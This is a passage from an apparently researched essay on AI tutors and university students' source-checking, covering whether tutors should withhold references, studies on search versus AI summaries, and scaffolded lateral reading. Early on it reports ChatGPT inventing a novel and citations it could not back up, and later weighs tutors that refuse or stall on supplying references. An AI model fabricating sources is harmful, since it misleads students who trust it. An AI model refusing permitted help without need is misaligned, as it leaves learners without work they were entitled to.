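Students rarely express doubt openly in chat logs. Ammari and colleagues found that only 7 of their 36 undergraduates sent messages questioning an answer's reliability, such as "are you sure". One student looking for recent young-adult fiction got an invented novel with a synopsis and a publication date. The student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops or libraries, and the student left after one unrelated question. Other students also left without objecting after ChatGPT gave citations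 it could not back up. The researchers interpret this as unspoken distrust. They may be right, but the first student might equally have believed the answer and gone to look for the novel. The logs also don't record checking outside the chat, so 7 out of 36 probably undercounts the students who check.

At least some students do notice when sources are wrong or don't exist. In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 49 undergraduates who used an AI writing tool for a week in a first-year writing course. Some of the four students they interviewed said that invented authors or dead links had prompted them to consult scholarly sources. One concluded that "you do need to check more carefully". Among the engineering students, too, wrong or non-existent sources accounted for nearly a quarter of the comments about problems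 with AI answers.

A student can therefore learn from a false reference, but only if she tries the link or looks up the author and discovers that it is false. The students in the writing course had instructors who wanted them to understand the limits of AI, which may have made them more alert. Students also have fewer chances to learn this way as web search makes dead links and invented authors less common. When a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for, neither check reveals the problem.

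### Students and other adults

A special rule for tutors would be easier to defend if students checked sources less than everyone else. No study described here gave students and other adults the same task, so the comparison has to be indirect. The largest dataset on adults comes from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025, looking at visits to pages where Google had placed an AI summary above the search results.

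| Study | Who | What they were doing | How often they opened a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Judging whether AI answers were accurate | Click rate of about 12% for ChatGPT, the most-clicked product |
| He and Liu | 372 US adults | Writing a short essay with at least four sources | 1.2 to 4.5 times each, or about 5% to 17% of the citations shown |
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults | Searching Google for their own purposes | About 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary |

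The 1% figure for adults is not directly comparable with the undergraduates' rate, which is twelve times as high, because many everyday searches need no source and the researchers counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary. People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when a summary was present, in 8% of visits compared with 15%. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of question and individual habits, but they cannot say that the summaries caused it. The adults in He and Liu's study are a better comparison because they had to cite what they found, and they opened sources at roughly the same rate as the students.

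Experienced researchers can also fail to check their sources. Zhao and colleagues traced fabricated references in published papers, each missed by at least one author with more training than an undergraduate. On the present evidence, leaving sources unopened looks like a general habit, and it is probably reasonable when little depends on the answer.

The habit may harm students more than other people. In the statistics experiment, the people who knew least beforehand lost the most from the chatbot's errors, and students spend much of their time on subjects they know little about. This supports extra help for all beginners, not only students. An assistant should give a lawyer reading about a medical condition for the first time the same protection that a tutor should give a first-year student.

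Students may also need to learn to check sources themselves. The phone-ban student's course may require this of her, while the lawyer may be content to have someone else check the sources and loses nothing if the answer is right. A rule that applies only to tutors would have to be justified by this difference, since the figures on clicking and reading give little reason to single students out.

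## Withholding references so that students search for themselves

A tutor can withhold a whole reference or only part of it. It might ask the phone-ban student to find her own articles, or give her every detail except the link. Most arguments about withholding apply only to some degrees of it.

### How much a tutor can hold back

| What the tutor does | What the phone-ban student receives | What she still has to do |
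|---|---|---|
| Refuses | An invitation to come back with whatever she finds | Everything |
| Gives search terms only | "Mobile phone policy" and "attainment", a word British researchers often use for exam results | Choose a database, search it and pick from the results |
| Names a database or an author | ERIC, a free database of education research, or the economists Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy, who studied phone bans in English schools | With the database, search and choose; with the authors, look up their article |
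| Gives references after an attempt | Five references, once she has tried a search of her own | Search first, then compare her results with the tutor's |
| Gives references at once | Five references | Read them |

Giving students search terms may help them more than it seems to. A student who types "exam results" into a database can miss a good article that uses "attainment" or "academic achievement" instead, and she may not discover those words alone. Giving an author's name is almost the same as giving the reference, since a search for "Beland Murphy phone ban" should find the article within a minute.

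The tutor's clues can also be wrong. If the tutor suggests an author it recalls from training who never wrote about phone bans, the student could spend half an hour looking for an article that does not exist, and then decide that she is bad at searching. A tutor that withholds references therefore still has to find real sources and check them before deciding how much to tell her.

A tutor that gives references "after an attempt" could wait for a set time or until the student shows some work. A timer is easy to build, but the student can wait it out without searching. Asking for work fits the purpose better, provided that the tutor reads it, because otherwise the student could paste in three random titles.

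An AI tutor that found five articles on phone bans should not tell a student it found none, even if it withholds all five, because that would mislead her about what research exists.

### Why a harder search might teach more

The case for withholding draws on older research about memory and practice. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave people pairs of related words. Some people read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to produce a word with the same meaning. People remembered words they had produced better than words they had only read, which psychologists call the generation effect.

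In *Memory and Metamemory Considerations in the Training of Human Beings* (1994), the psychologist Robert Bjork argued that some conditions slow people down during practice but improve what they can remember and use later, such as spreading practice over several days. He called these desirable difficulties. Teachers and learners can easily undervalue them because they tend to judge a lesson by how well the practice went. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), Elizabeth and Robert Bjork added that a difficulty is undesirable if the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to overcome it.

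In *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*, Koedinger and Aleven (2007) applied similar ideas to software that coaches students through mathematics problems step by step. Students save time and avoid errors when the software gives them information, but they may take in little. If it withholds information, they have to think, but may flounder. The assistance dilemma is how to balance the two, and Koedinger and Aleven concluded that existing theory was not precise enough to predict the right balance for a particular lesson.

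These ideas support withholding references only indirectly. The generation effect concerns memory for what a person produces, but the phone-ban student needs to improve her searching skills more than she needs to remember an article's title. Slamecka and Graf also made their clues easy enough that people nearly always found the word. A tutor that supplies search terms gives similar help, while one that refuses may leave a beginner unable to find sources.

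The argument for withholding needs three premises:

1. Searching for sources teaches the student something she will use later.
2. If the tutor supplies the references, she will not do that searching.
3. What she learns is worth the time it takes and any harm to the essay.

The argument for withholding references also assumes that students who aren't given them will search for them, when they could ask another model instead. None of the experiments below gave references to some students, withheld them from others, and later tested how well both groups could find sources alone. The evidence for each premise is therefore indirect.

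### Search compared with summaries

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence that searching teaches something. It reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In most of them, people learned about an everyday topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI model or ordinary search results, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used the model felt they had learned less, and they wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. Other people then read the advice without knowing which tool the writer had used, and were less willing to follow it when the writer had learned from a model.

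A model's answer may contain different information from a page of search results, which could explain why people gain shallower knowledge from it. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,979 people that controlled for this. Everyone typed a single query and received the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary. The people who read the summary still gained shallower knowledge. The result was similar in another experiment, where everyone used Google and the only difference was whether they learned from the ordinary links or from Google's AI summary.

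Adding links to the summaries did not remove the difference. In that experiment, which had roughly 800 participants, only about one in four people clicked any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, attributes the results to "friction", because people who search have to open pages, interpret them and fit them together, while people who read a summary skip most of that work. According to *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, people in an earlier study who did online research with a search engine reported more mental effort than those who used ChatGPT, and appeared to engage more deeply.

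Melumad and Yun compared search with summaries, though, not with bare lists of references. The phone-ban student who receives five titles still has to open the articles and work out how they fit together. In the experiment with a single query, the people who learned more deeply hardly searched, because the researchers had chosen the websites for them. The learners' advantage must have come mostly from reading and combining sources. If that carries over to essays, perhaps a tutor should give her the references but hold back its summary of the five articles.

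The measure of depth also has limits. Nobody tested what participants remembered a week later. Their fee did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to put in more effort than a summary required. People who used summaries also spent less time learning, which could explain some of the gap.

### Students who learned more with AI

An experiment similar to the phone-ban essay produced the opposite result when students had a fixed amount of time and some reason to learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. They let some students use any AI tool and banned AI for the rest, who had Google, Wikipedia and the library website. Each correct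 answer on the later tests earned a ticket in a prize draw.

On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI answered about 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the others. A week later, the scores were 54% and 50%. The students who had been allowed to use AI also wrote a somewhat better second essay a week later without it, especially in their use of evidence. The later gains in test scores and overall essay quality fall just short of statistical significance. Rule-breaking was more common among students allowed to use AI and may explain some of the gain on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that it accounts for only about a fifth.

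With access to AI, the share of learning time students spent reading and searching rose from 44.5% to about 49%, while the share spent writing fell. In a session of just over half an hour, that is an extra minute and a half of reading and searching. The figure combines the two activities and comes from students' own estimates, so it doesn't show that they searched more diligently, but it counts against the assumption that students with an AI assistant will stop looking for themselves.

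The results seemed to depend on what students asked the model to do. Most of those who used it asked for explanations, and their test scores were still higher a week later. The few who had the model do the work for them submitted highly rated first essays, but their advantage disappeared when they wrote without it. Students chose how to use the model, so other differences between them may explain these results. Asking for five references falls between the two uses, because the model finds the sources but the student still has to read them and write the essay.

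In a smaller experiment, reported in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) randomly assigned 96 vocational students to use an AI model, web search or both, and told all of them to verify what they found. Students with only the model finished fastest and checked least, while those with only web search took the longest. Those with both did best on a second, similar task, and 78% of them tried to check one source against another.

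The students kept their assigned tools for the second task, so the scores do not show what they could do alone. Still, the experiment gives little support for making a student search without AI help. The group with both tools could use the model to clarify the question or choose keywords, and look for evidence on the web. A tutor that suggests "attainment" as a keyword and sends the phone-ban student to ERIC would help her in much the same way.

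Unlike some other comparisons, Divekar, Guerra and Gonzalez (2025) found no overall difference in learning between people who used an AI model and people who used search, although the AI users had richer interactions. They suggest that the model shifts learners' effort from finding and combining sources to working out what they don't yet understand. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

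### Withholding answers in mathematics

Supporters of withholding often point to a large experiment in Turkish high schools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students a tool much like ordinary ChatGPT, a tutor with safeguards, or no AI while they practised mathematics. The tutor drew on material from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, gave students hints rather than simply handing over answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

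| Help during practice | Practice grade, compared with no AI | Exam grade, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tool like ordinary ChatGPT | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | No statistically significant difference |

The safeguards largely removed the harm that the ordinary tool did, but the students who had the tutor did no better on the exam than those without AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against treating this as proof that the tutor improved learning. Students with the tutor did much better in practice, so a lecturer who saw only the practice grades would have thought it a great success.

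The tutor withheld answers but also gave teachers' hints, which may have helped as much, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments, including this one, that steered students towards different uses of the same AI tool. Later test scores rose in four of them, but the methods included written advice and compulsory note-taking as well as withheld answers. Getting students to do more of the thinking often seems to help, and withholding answers is one of several ways to do that.

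Whether the mathematics case carries over to references depends on the assignment. In a mathematics exercise, the student has to learn to produce the answer, just as in a library-skills exercise the student has to learn to find the five articles. For the phone-ban essay, the references are closer to raw material, and a student who is given them still has to make an argument.

A tutor can also withhold answers without helping students on exams. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied 148 students in an American university course on mathematical proof. Their system combined a chatbot that asked questions and gave partial hints with a separate tool that commented on students' draft proofs. Students who got access earlier scored higher on homework during that period, but not on the exams.

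Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the next exam, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier marks and confidence. They found no such link for the tool that required a draft. That fits the idea of asking students for an attempt first, but struggling students may turn to a chatbot more often, and the researchers warn against concluding that the chatbot lowered marks.

### Making the student go first

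Giving references after a student has searched for them looks like a sensible compromise, because the phone-ban student does some searching and still gets her five articles. Two experiments tested delayed help directly, but neither involved references.

In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) studied 97 graduate students in an online data science course. The students read faulty code and wrote a hint for the person who had written it. One group worked alone, another could see an AI-written hint at any time, and a third had to write their own hint before seeing the AI's and revising. About 45% of the hints by students working alone identified none of the mistakes in the code, compared with 25% in the group with AI on demand and 12.5% in the group that saw the AI's hint second.

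Students with delayed help produced better work than those with no AI, but their advantage over students with AI on demand was not statistically significant. The delay did not clearly improve learning. On a test at the end of the course, students with delayed help scored 5.67 out of 10 on average, those working alone scored 5.70, and those with AI on demand scored 4.75. Only 55 students were in this comparison, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Students with delayed help also took longer at first, typically spending about 28 minutes on the first exercise, compared with 11 or 12 in the other groups, although the gap nearly closed in the second week.

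About 39% of students who saw the AI's hint only after writing their own then made at least one change that harmed theirs, often by adding something unnecessary or giving away the whole solution. One student removed a correct point, possibly because the AI had not mentioned it. A student researching phone bans could similarly drop a good article she found herself because it isn't on the tutor's list.

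The other experiment, which compared delayed with immediate help, is the best evidence against a waiting rule. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students in Berlin study a seven-page extract from an economics textbook for 25 minutes before a test. The tutor answered questions using the course material. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that students would do better if they had to read alone for the first ten minutes.

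| Access to the tutor | Students | Average time before first question | Test score, compared with no tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | – | – |
| After 10 minutes | 120 | 11.2 minutes | 3.4% higher (not statistically significant) |
| Throughout | 102 | 5.7 minutes | 8.6% higher |

The prediction failed. Students with access throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those without a tutor, enough to lift an average student past roughly 63% of that group. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations above the students who had to wait. The abstract calls this second gap significant, but its *p*-value is 0.066. If waiting made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a hundred, and researchers usually want fewer than five. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true gap between zero and about 0.4 standard deviations. Free access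 may therefore be no better than delayed access, but the data make a large benefit from waiting unlikely, at least on a test like this one.

Students read even without the rule. Those with free access to the tutor read for nearly six minutes before their first question, then gradually asked more. Those who had to wait asked a burst of questions as soon as the tutor opened. Fischer and colleagues suspect that confusion had built up during the wait. But nobody could take notes, so students had to remember all their questions, which probably made the delay more disruptive than it would be for students who could write them down.

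The design leaves other explanations open. The students who waited also had ten fewer minutes with the tutor, which could explain their lower scores. The test followed immediately, and the benefits of a desirable difficulty often appear only later. Above all, the tutor explained a text that everyone already had, so students were learning economics rather than how to find a textbook.

Even with those limits, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about adding a timer to an AI tutor. A waiting rule can seem obviously right to students and researchers and still be useless. Participants thought that a student should read for 15 to 17 minutes before using the tutor, but the experiment's milder rule did not help.

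Asking for work may succeed where a timer fails, because it gives the tutor something to respond to. If the phone-ban student brings back her search terms, the tutor can see that she searched for "exam results" and missed the word "attainment". A ten-minute wait would give it no information about her. Singh and colleagues' results are consistent with this but do not show a gain in learning.

### Students who go elsewhere

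An AI tutor that withholds references can teach students only if they keep using it. In *It's Not How They Talk, It's Who They Are* (Xuan, Salminen and colleagues, 2026), 96 students with no earlier experience of AI used an educational chatbot during a ten-week course. By the end, 77% had moved to general-purpose chatbots.

The figure is alarming for anyone designing a tutor, but it does not measure how many students leave because the tutor withholds references. Xuan and colleagues report that the students preferred the comprehensive answers of general chatbots to the controlled accuracy of a system tied to the curriculum. A course chatbot that gave out every reference in its collection could lose students for the same reason. People new to AI may also move on to better-known products anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many would have.

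*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) compared programming assistants that answered directly with Socratic ones, which guide students by asking questions. Twenty of the 132 students (15%) said they had used another chatbot during the experiment. That figure covers all the assistants, so it doesn't show how many students did so because of the Socratic style. One student who used a Socratic assistant called it "super rigid", and another complained that it kept answering questions with more questions.

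Some of the trouble arose because the assistant lacked context. Students whose Socratic assistant had no access to the programming problem sent an average of 11.1 messages per problem. When it had access, they sent 5.1, not many more than the 4 to 5 sent to the direct assistants. A tutor that withholds references from the phone-ban student would likewise do better if it had the assignment and a list of the databases her library subscribes to. Otherwise she has to explain all this before she gets a hint.

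In the course on mathematical proof, some students tried to get the chatbot to give them a solution instead of hints. The researchers checked 80 conversations and found that it did not do so in any of them. A company can evidently build a tutor that withholds solutions, but students in that course could use other resources for homework, so the chatbot's refusals did not make anyone do the work. Fischer and colleagues blocked other websites in their laboratory, so students could not avoid the delay, but it still didn't help them.

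When a student leaves a tutor, the loss depends on what other help it would have given her. The phone-ban student might have asked whether her best article measured exam results. If a refusal at the start sends her to another model for references, she may ask that question there too, or never ask it. A tutor that gives a clue or accepts a short attempt is less likely to drive her away than one that refuses, so it is more likely to be available when she has to judge what she found.

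### Time, library training and expertise

Students learn little from some of the time they spend searching. The phone-ban student may spend part of an hour resetting her library password, closing pop-ups and finding out that an article is behind a paywall. She needs to learn how the library login works, but only once. Choosing better search terms and telling a relevant article from one on a related topic are the parts worth practising, and a tutor could take over much of the rest. In the vocational-college experiment, students with only web search took longest and did not get the best results, which suggests that some of their extra time taught them little.

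Suppose finding references herself takes a student an extra hour and makes each later search ten minutes shorter. She recovers the hour after six searches. A first-year with three years of essays ahead will easily do that many, while someone taking one evening class may never do so. The ten minutes is a guess, since nobody has measured the saving, but any defence of withholding references depends on some figure like it. The calculation also leaves out any improvement in the sources she finds, which might matter more than speed.

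Students without library training would probably suffer most. A student whose school had a librarian may know what to do when told to "try a database", while a classmate without that training types the whole essay question into Google. The classmate has more to learn from searching, but she is more likely to give up or return with poor articles. In the data science experiment, nearly half the hints from students working alone identified no mistake. The researchers suspect that some of these students made little effort because they got the marks for completing the task, however well they did it. A student who just needs five titles by Friday could make similarly little effort if a tutor refuses to supply references.

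Fischer and colleagues found what they call only suggestive evidence that the weaker students gained most from the tutor. In the proof course, students with less confidence in their ability used both forms of AI help more. A rule that takes help away would therefore do the most harm to students who rely on it, even if it applied to everyone equally. Giving students search terms and an example of a good search would reduce this problem without giving them the articles.

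A doctoral student who has searched the same database for four years gains almost nothing from another evening of searching it. A tutor that withholds references therefore needs some way to stop once a student can search well. This conflicts with the usual advice on fading, which is to give less help as a learner improves. Here the tutor should give more help, by supplying the finished list once the student is a competent searcher.

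### When withholding is defensible

The case for withholding references is strongest in a library-skills exercise, where the student is learning to find sources. The tutor should hold back the references, suggest search terms if she gets stuck, and comment on what she finds. The mathematics experiment supports withholding in this case, since students who could get answers from an ordinary chatbot later did worse on what they had been practising.

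The case for withholding references is weak when an essay is marked on its argument. The student needs evidence to argue from, and students in Contractor and Reyes' study learned more about their topics when they could use AI as they chose. A tutor might suggest that the student look for the first two articles herself, but it should give her the references if she declines.

Some courses fall between these cases because they want students both to make an argument and to learn to search. Here it seems reasonable for the tutor to ask students to try a short search first, provided that it knows the assignment, responds to what the student tried and lets her skip the exercise when a deadline is close. Refusing outright to supply references has little benefit even in a library exercise, because a student who can't find anything gets no practice in choosing between articles. A fixed delay did no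 better than free access in the one experiment that compared them.

A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give one group of first-years five references at once and ask another group to search for themselves first. A month later, both groups would research a new topic without AI. The researchers would need to record how many good articles each student found, how long it took, and how many students in the second group had quietly asked another chatbot. If those who searched first did no better a month later, withholding references would be hard to defend, even in the library exercise.

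## Guiding students through checking a source

Once the phone-ban student has an article, someone has to check it before she cites it, whether she found it or the tutor supplied it. Students open few of the references they get from AI models, so telling her to check her sources will probably change little. A scaffolding tutor would go through the checks with her and do less each time.

### Five checks on one article

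| Check | What the tutor can do | What the student must do | What goes wrong if the tutor does it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the article exist? | Send her to the library catalogue or the journal's website | Find the record | She has no defence when another model invents an article |
| Are the details right? | Fetch the publisher's record | Compare it with the reference | Very little |
| Who stands behind it? | Suggest a search for the authors, the journal or the funder | Read what others say about them | She adopts the tutor's opinion and can't form her own about the next article |
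| What does it say? | Explain unfamiliar statistics and point her to the results | Read the results and put the finding in her own words | She cites a summary, which may overstate the finding |
| Does it support her claim? | Ask what the researchers measured, and in whom | Compare the finding with her sentence, and change the sentence if necessary | She can't defend her argument when the lecturer questions it |

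A student learns much more from some source checks than from others. Comparing a citation's year with the publisher's record teaches her almost nothing after the second time, and software does it well, so the tutor may as well do it for her. Looking up whether an article exists is nearly as mechanical, but she should do it by hand a few times because she will also use models that don't check. Deciding whether a study supports her claim takes judgement, and it is the check that models with web search most often get wrong. If she leaves it to the tutor, she won't notice the tutor's mistakes.

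A tutor could overdo this. Five checks on each of five references come to 25 questions, more than most students with an essay to write would tolerate. It seems better to run every check on the article that matters most to the student's argument and check the others more lightly.

### Checklists and lateral reading

Many students learn to judge a source with a checklist, such as the popular CRAAP test, a long list of questions about the source's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) contrasts such lists, which encourage close reading of the source itself, with lateral reading, or leaving the source to see what others say about it.

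Professional fact-checkers practised lateral reading before schools taught it. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge unfamiliar websites: 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. One task was to compare articles on school bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the largest professional body for children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of a few hundred that broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples, and its article advised schools against treating any group of pupils as especially at risk.

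All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians wouldn't commit to either, and 60% of the students chose the College. On average, the fact-checkers spent about half a minute on the College's page before leaving to find out who ran it. One left after eight seconds and read the College's Wikipedia entry. Most of the historians and students judged the site by what they saw on it, such as its official-looking logo and scientific layout.

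Seven of the ten historians commented on the references under the College's article and took them as a sign that they could trust the content. The ten references included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs. This should worry anyone who gets answers from an AI model, since a model can easily produce a respectable-looking list of references.

Another website argued against raising the minimum wage. It belonged to a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, though the site did not say so. All the fact-checkers traced it to the firm or its owner, in under three and a half minutes on average. Six of the historians and 40% of the students did the same, and those students took about seven minutes. Lateral reading isn't always quicker, though. When asked who had paid for a lawsuit, the students were the fastest to name the person, while the fact-checkers spent longer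 choosing good sources and confirming the answer.

The groups were small, and the fact-checkers check sources for a living. The tasks also dealt with contested political issues, where the main danger is a source with a hidden interest. With journal articles, the danger is more often that a respectable study doesn't show what the student needs it to show. She can still read laterally about an article by finding out who funded it, whether the journal has withdrawn it and whether later studies agree. But she has to read the article itself to learn whether the researchers measured exam results or attention in class, and historians are good at that kind of reading.

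The CRAAP checklist still has some value. Authority and purpose are the right things to ask about, and a student can leave the page to answer those questions. Currency and relevance also matter for an essay, and lateral reading doesn't settle either. But the College's article would do well on a quick run through the checklist, since it is relevant, a doctor wrote it, and it cites medical journals. A tutor could keep the questions and send the student to other sources to answer the ones about authority and purpose.

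### How well students learn lateral reading

Students can learn enough lateral reading in a few hours to do better on a test. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with about 500 high school students in one American city. Half the students had six 50-minute lessons as part of a compulsory course on government, and the rest had the usual course. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the students who had the lessons did twice as well as before at spotting dubious websites. They still earned only half the available points.

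In one lesson, the teacher judges a website by its appearance, then the students look it up elsewhere and compare what they learned. The website belongs to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that independent evaluators rate highly, though its plain design and requests for money might put students off. Lateral reading can therefore give students reason to trust a source as well as to doubt it. After an earlier pilot with 441 students, the researchers decided to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading. A tutor that introduces all five checks in one sitting might also be teaching too many strategies at once.

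Brodsky and colleagues tested similar teaching at an American college. In a first-year civics course, 136 students had six class sessions on fact-checking and three online assignments, while 94 students with the same instructors had the usual course. About two weeks after the last session, the first group was more likely to read laterally and to judge correctly whether they could trust online information.

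The largest classroom study, *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, involved 2,278 middle and high school students and compared some of their classes with others taught by the same teachers. Sam Wineburg, writing in Education Week (2023), reports a sixfold increase in fact-checking techniques after seven hours of teaching in a Canadian study, presumably this one. Most students could still not be using the techniques after a sixfold increase, since a rise from 5% of students to 30% would be sixfold.

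*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) is a better guide to the typical benefit. It combines 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. On average, the teaching improved people's judgement by 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about two-thirds of those who weren't taught. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared. But results varied widely, and the researchers estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.33 and 1.17 standard deviations, so some versions of the lessons might help a lot and others not at all.

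It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a randomised study of 2,666 adults in Germany. Training in lateral reading or in searching for evidence about a claim brought small improvements, not all of them statistically significant. Two weeks later, trained and untrained participants had both improved, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups.

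Fendt and colleagues suggest that repeated practice may make the teaching more effective. An AI tutor might have an advantage here because it could prompt a student whenever she is about to use a source, over three years of essays, whereas a course ends after six lessons. None of these trials tested that.

### Checking the tutor's own answers

Human teachers led the classroom trials, and the students practised on ordinary web pages. Teaching in person may not be essential, since *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students did better on a test at the end of a self-paced online course than on one at the start. But an AI tutor complicates this, because students should also learn to check the tutor's own answers.

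*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University in the United States that teaches students to check AI-assisted literature reviews. Students learn to adjust how much they check to the method the tool used. They check every reference that a model recalled from training, but only a quarter of the details that a research tool extracted from papers it had retrieved.

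This saves time on a review with a hundred sources. The phone-ban student has only five, so checking a quarter of them means checking about one. If one of the five doesn't support her claim, a single random check has only a 20% chance of finding it. Retrieval makes invented articles rarer but still leaves many unsupported citations, so she should check every source that matters to her argument, however the tutor found it.

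After the course, students reported much more confidence in spotting false AI output, a gain of about 1.45 standard deviations, but this doesn't show whether they became better at spotting it.

A tutor can also undermine the lesson by doing the student's checking for her. If she asks who funded an article and the tutor answers, she never leaves the chat and is back to judging a source by what is on the screen. *Enhanced Bloom's Educational Taxonomy for Fostering Information Literacy* (2025) calls testing an answer only by questioning the model further "internal evaluation", and rates it as more convenient but riskier than turning to outside sources. For at least some checks, then, the tutor should send her to a catalogue, a search engine or a librarian and ask what she found there.

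### When the tutor should stop prompting

Support that helps a novice can become redundant, or even get in the way, once the learner knows more. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, Momeni and Hoeber (2026) give it as a reason not to expect AI support to help everyone equally. If a student already looks up funders, a tutor's reminder to do so takes her attention away from the article.

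Too much prompting can also harm a novice. If the tutor always asks who paid for a study, she may get good at answering the question without learning to ask it herself. Gogovi uses the term scaffold dependency for AI help that replaces a skill instead of building it. Fading, or gradually withdrawing the prompts, is meant to prevent this, but the tutor needs some way to decide when to fade.

As a rough rule, a tutor can decide whether to prompt a student to make a particular check by comparing the time the prompt takes with the time it saves. Suppose the probability that she would do the check correctly without a prompt is *q*, a prompt takes her *c* minutes, and a missed check loses her *b* minutes on average, including the time to repair the essay and some allowance for lost marks. If a prompt always works, it saves her (1 − *q*) × *b* minutes on average, so it is worth giving only while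 (1 − *q*) × *b* is greater than *c*. The tutor should therefore stop once *q* rises above 1 − *c*/*b*.

If a prompt takes a student one minute and a missed check wastes ten, the tutor should stop prompting when she gets the check right 90% of the time without help. If missing it would mean spending forty minutes rewriting a whole paragraph, the tutor should continue until she reaches 97.5%. The tutor should therefore phase out the prompts for each check separately. She will soon remember to look in the catalogue, but may need prompts for much longer on whether a study supports her claim, especially in an unfamiliar subject.

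The formula leaves out what the student learns. She can practise remembering a check only when nobody reminds her, so in a low-stakes exercise the tutor should stop reminding her sooner and point out afterwards what she missed. The tutor also can't estimate *q* unless it stops reminding her.

The tutor could prompt every check on a student's first article or two, then wait until she says she has finished and raise only the checks she left out. Once she has done a check unprompted on three articles in a row, at least one of them in a later session, the tutor could stop prompting it and only occasionally look at whether she still does it. If she then misses it, the tutor should start prompting it again. Three is a guess, since no experiment described here tested such a rule. A student who remembers a check half the time has a 13% chance of passing by luck, but one who remembers it 80% of the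 time has a 51% chance, so the tutor keeps looking occasionally to catch her lapses.

A tutor with no record of earlier sessions can start by letting the student check one article without help. This takes a beginner a few minutes and avoids explaining the library catalogue to a doctoral student who already knows how to use it.

### One article, with full and faded support

Suppose one of the student's five articles is an invented study of phone bans in forty secondary schools, and she wants to cite it for the sentence "Phone bans raise exam results."

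With full support, the tutor first asks, "Can you find the article in the catalogue, and do the authors and year match?" The student finds it, and they match. The tutor then asks who paid for the study. She finds the name of a charitable trust at the end of the article and says that a trust sounds independent. "You can't tell that from its name," the tutor replies. "Open a new tab and see what anyone else says about it." She finds a newspaper report that a company selling lockable phone pouches funds the trust. The tutor asks how she knows the newspaper is right. She finds the same fact in the trust's published accounts, and asks whether she has to drop the article. "No," the tutor says, "but look for a study by someone with nothing to sell. What did this article find?"

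A student tells the tutor that marks went up, which she read in the summary. The tutor sends her to the results and asks whose marks went up. After a few minutes, she sees that they rose only among the lowest-scoring fifth of pupils. The tutor asks whether her sentence still fits, and she changes it to "In one study of forty schools, marks rose among the weakest pupils after a ban."

Now suppose she comes to the same article after checking several others in earlier weeks. The tutor asks only, "Would you cite it, and for what?" She reports that the catalogue record matches, that a pouch company funds the trust, and that she has found an independent study to compare with it. But she would cite the article for the claim that bans raise exam results. The tutor asks, "Whose results?", and she goes back to the article and corrects her sentence. Next time, the tutor would leave her to check the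 catalogue and the funder herself, but would still ask about the claim if she missed the problem again.

The question about the newspaper comes from the American high school lessons, in which students had to explain why they trusted the sources they used for checking. The tutor could ask about the weakest pupils only because it had the full text and had understood the results. If it had seen only the summary, it might have accepted her original sentence.

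### Experiments with guided AI help

Several experiments from 2026 tested AI tools that guide people or share the work with them. None taught students to check references, but they are relevant to whether guidance has any effect after it ends.

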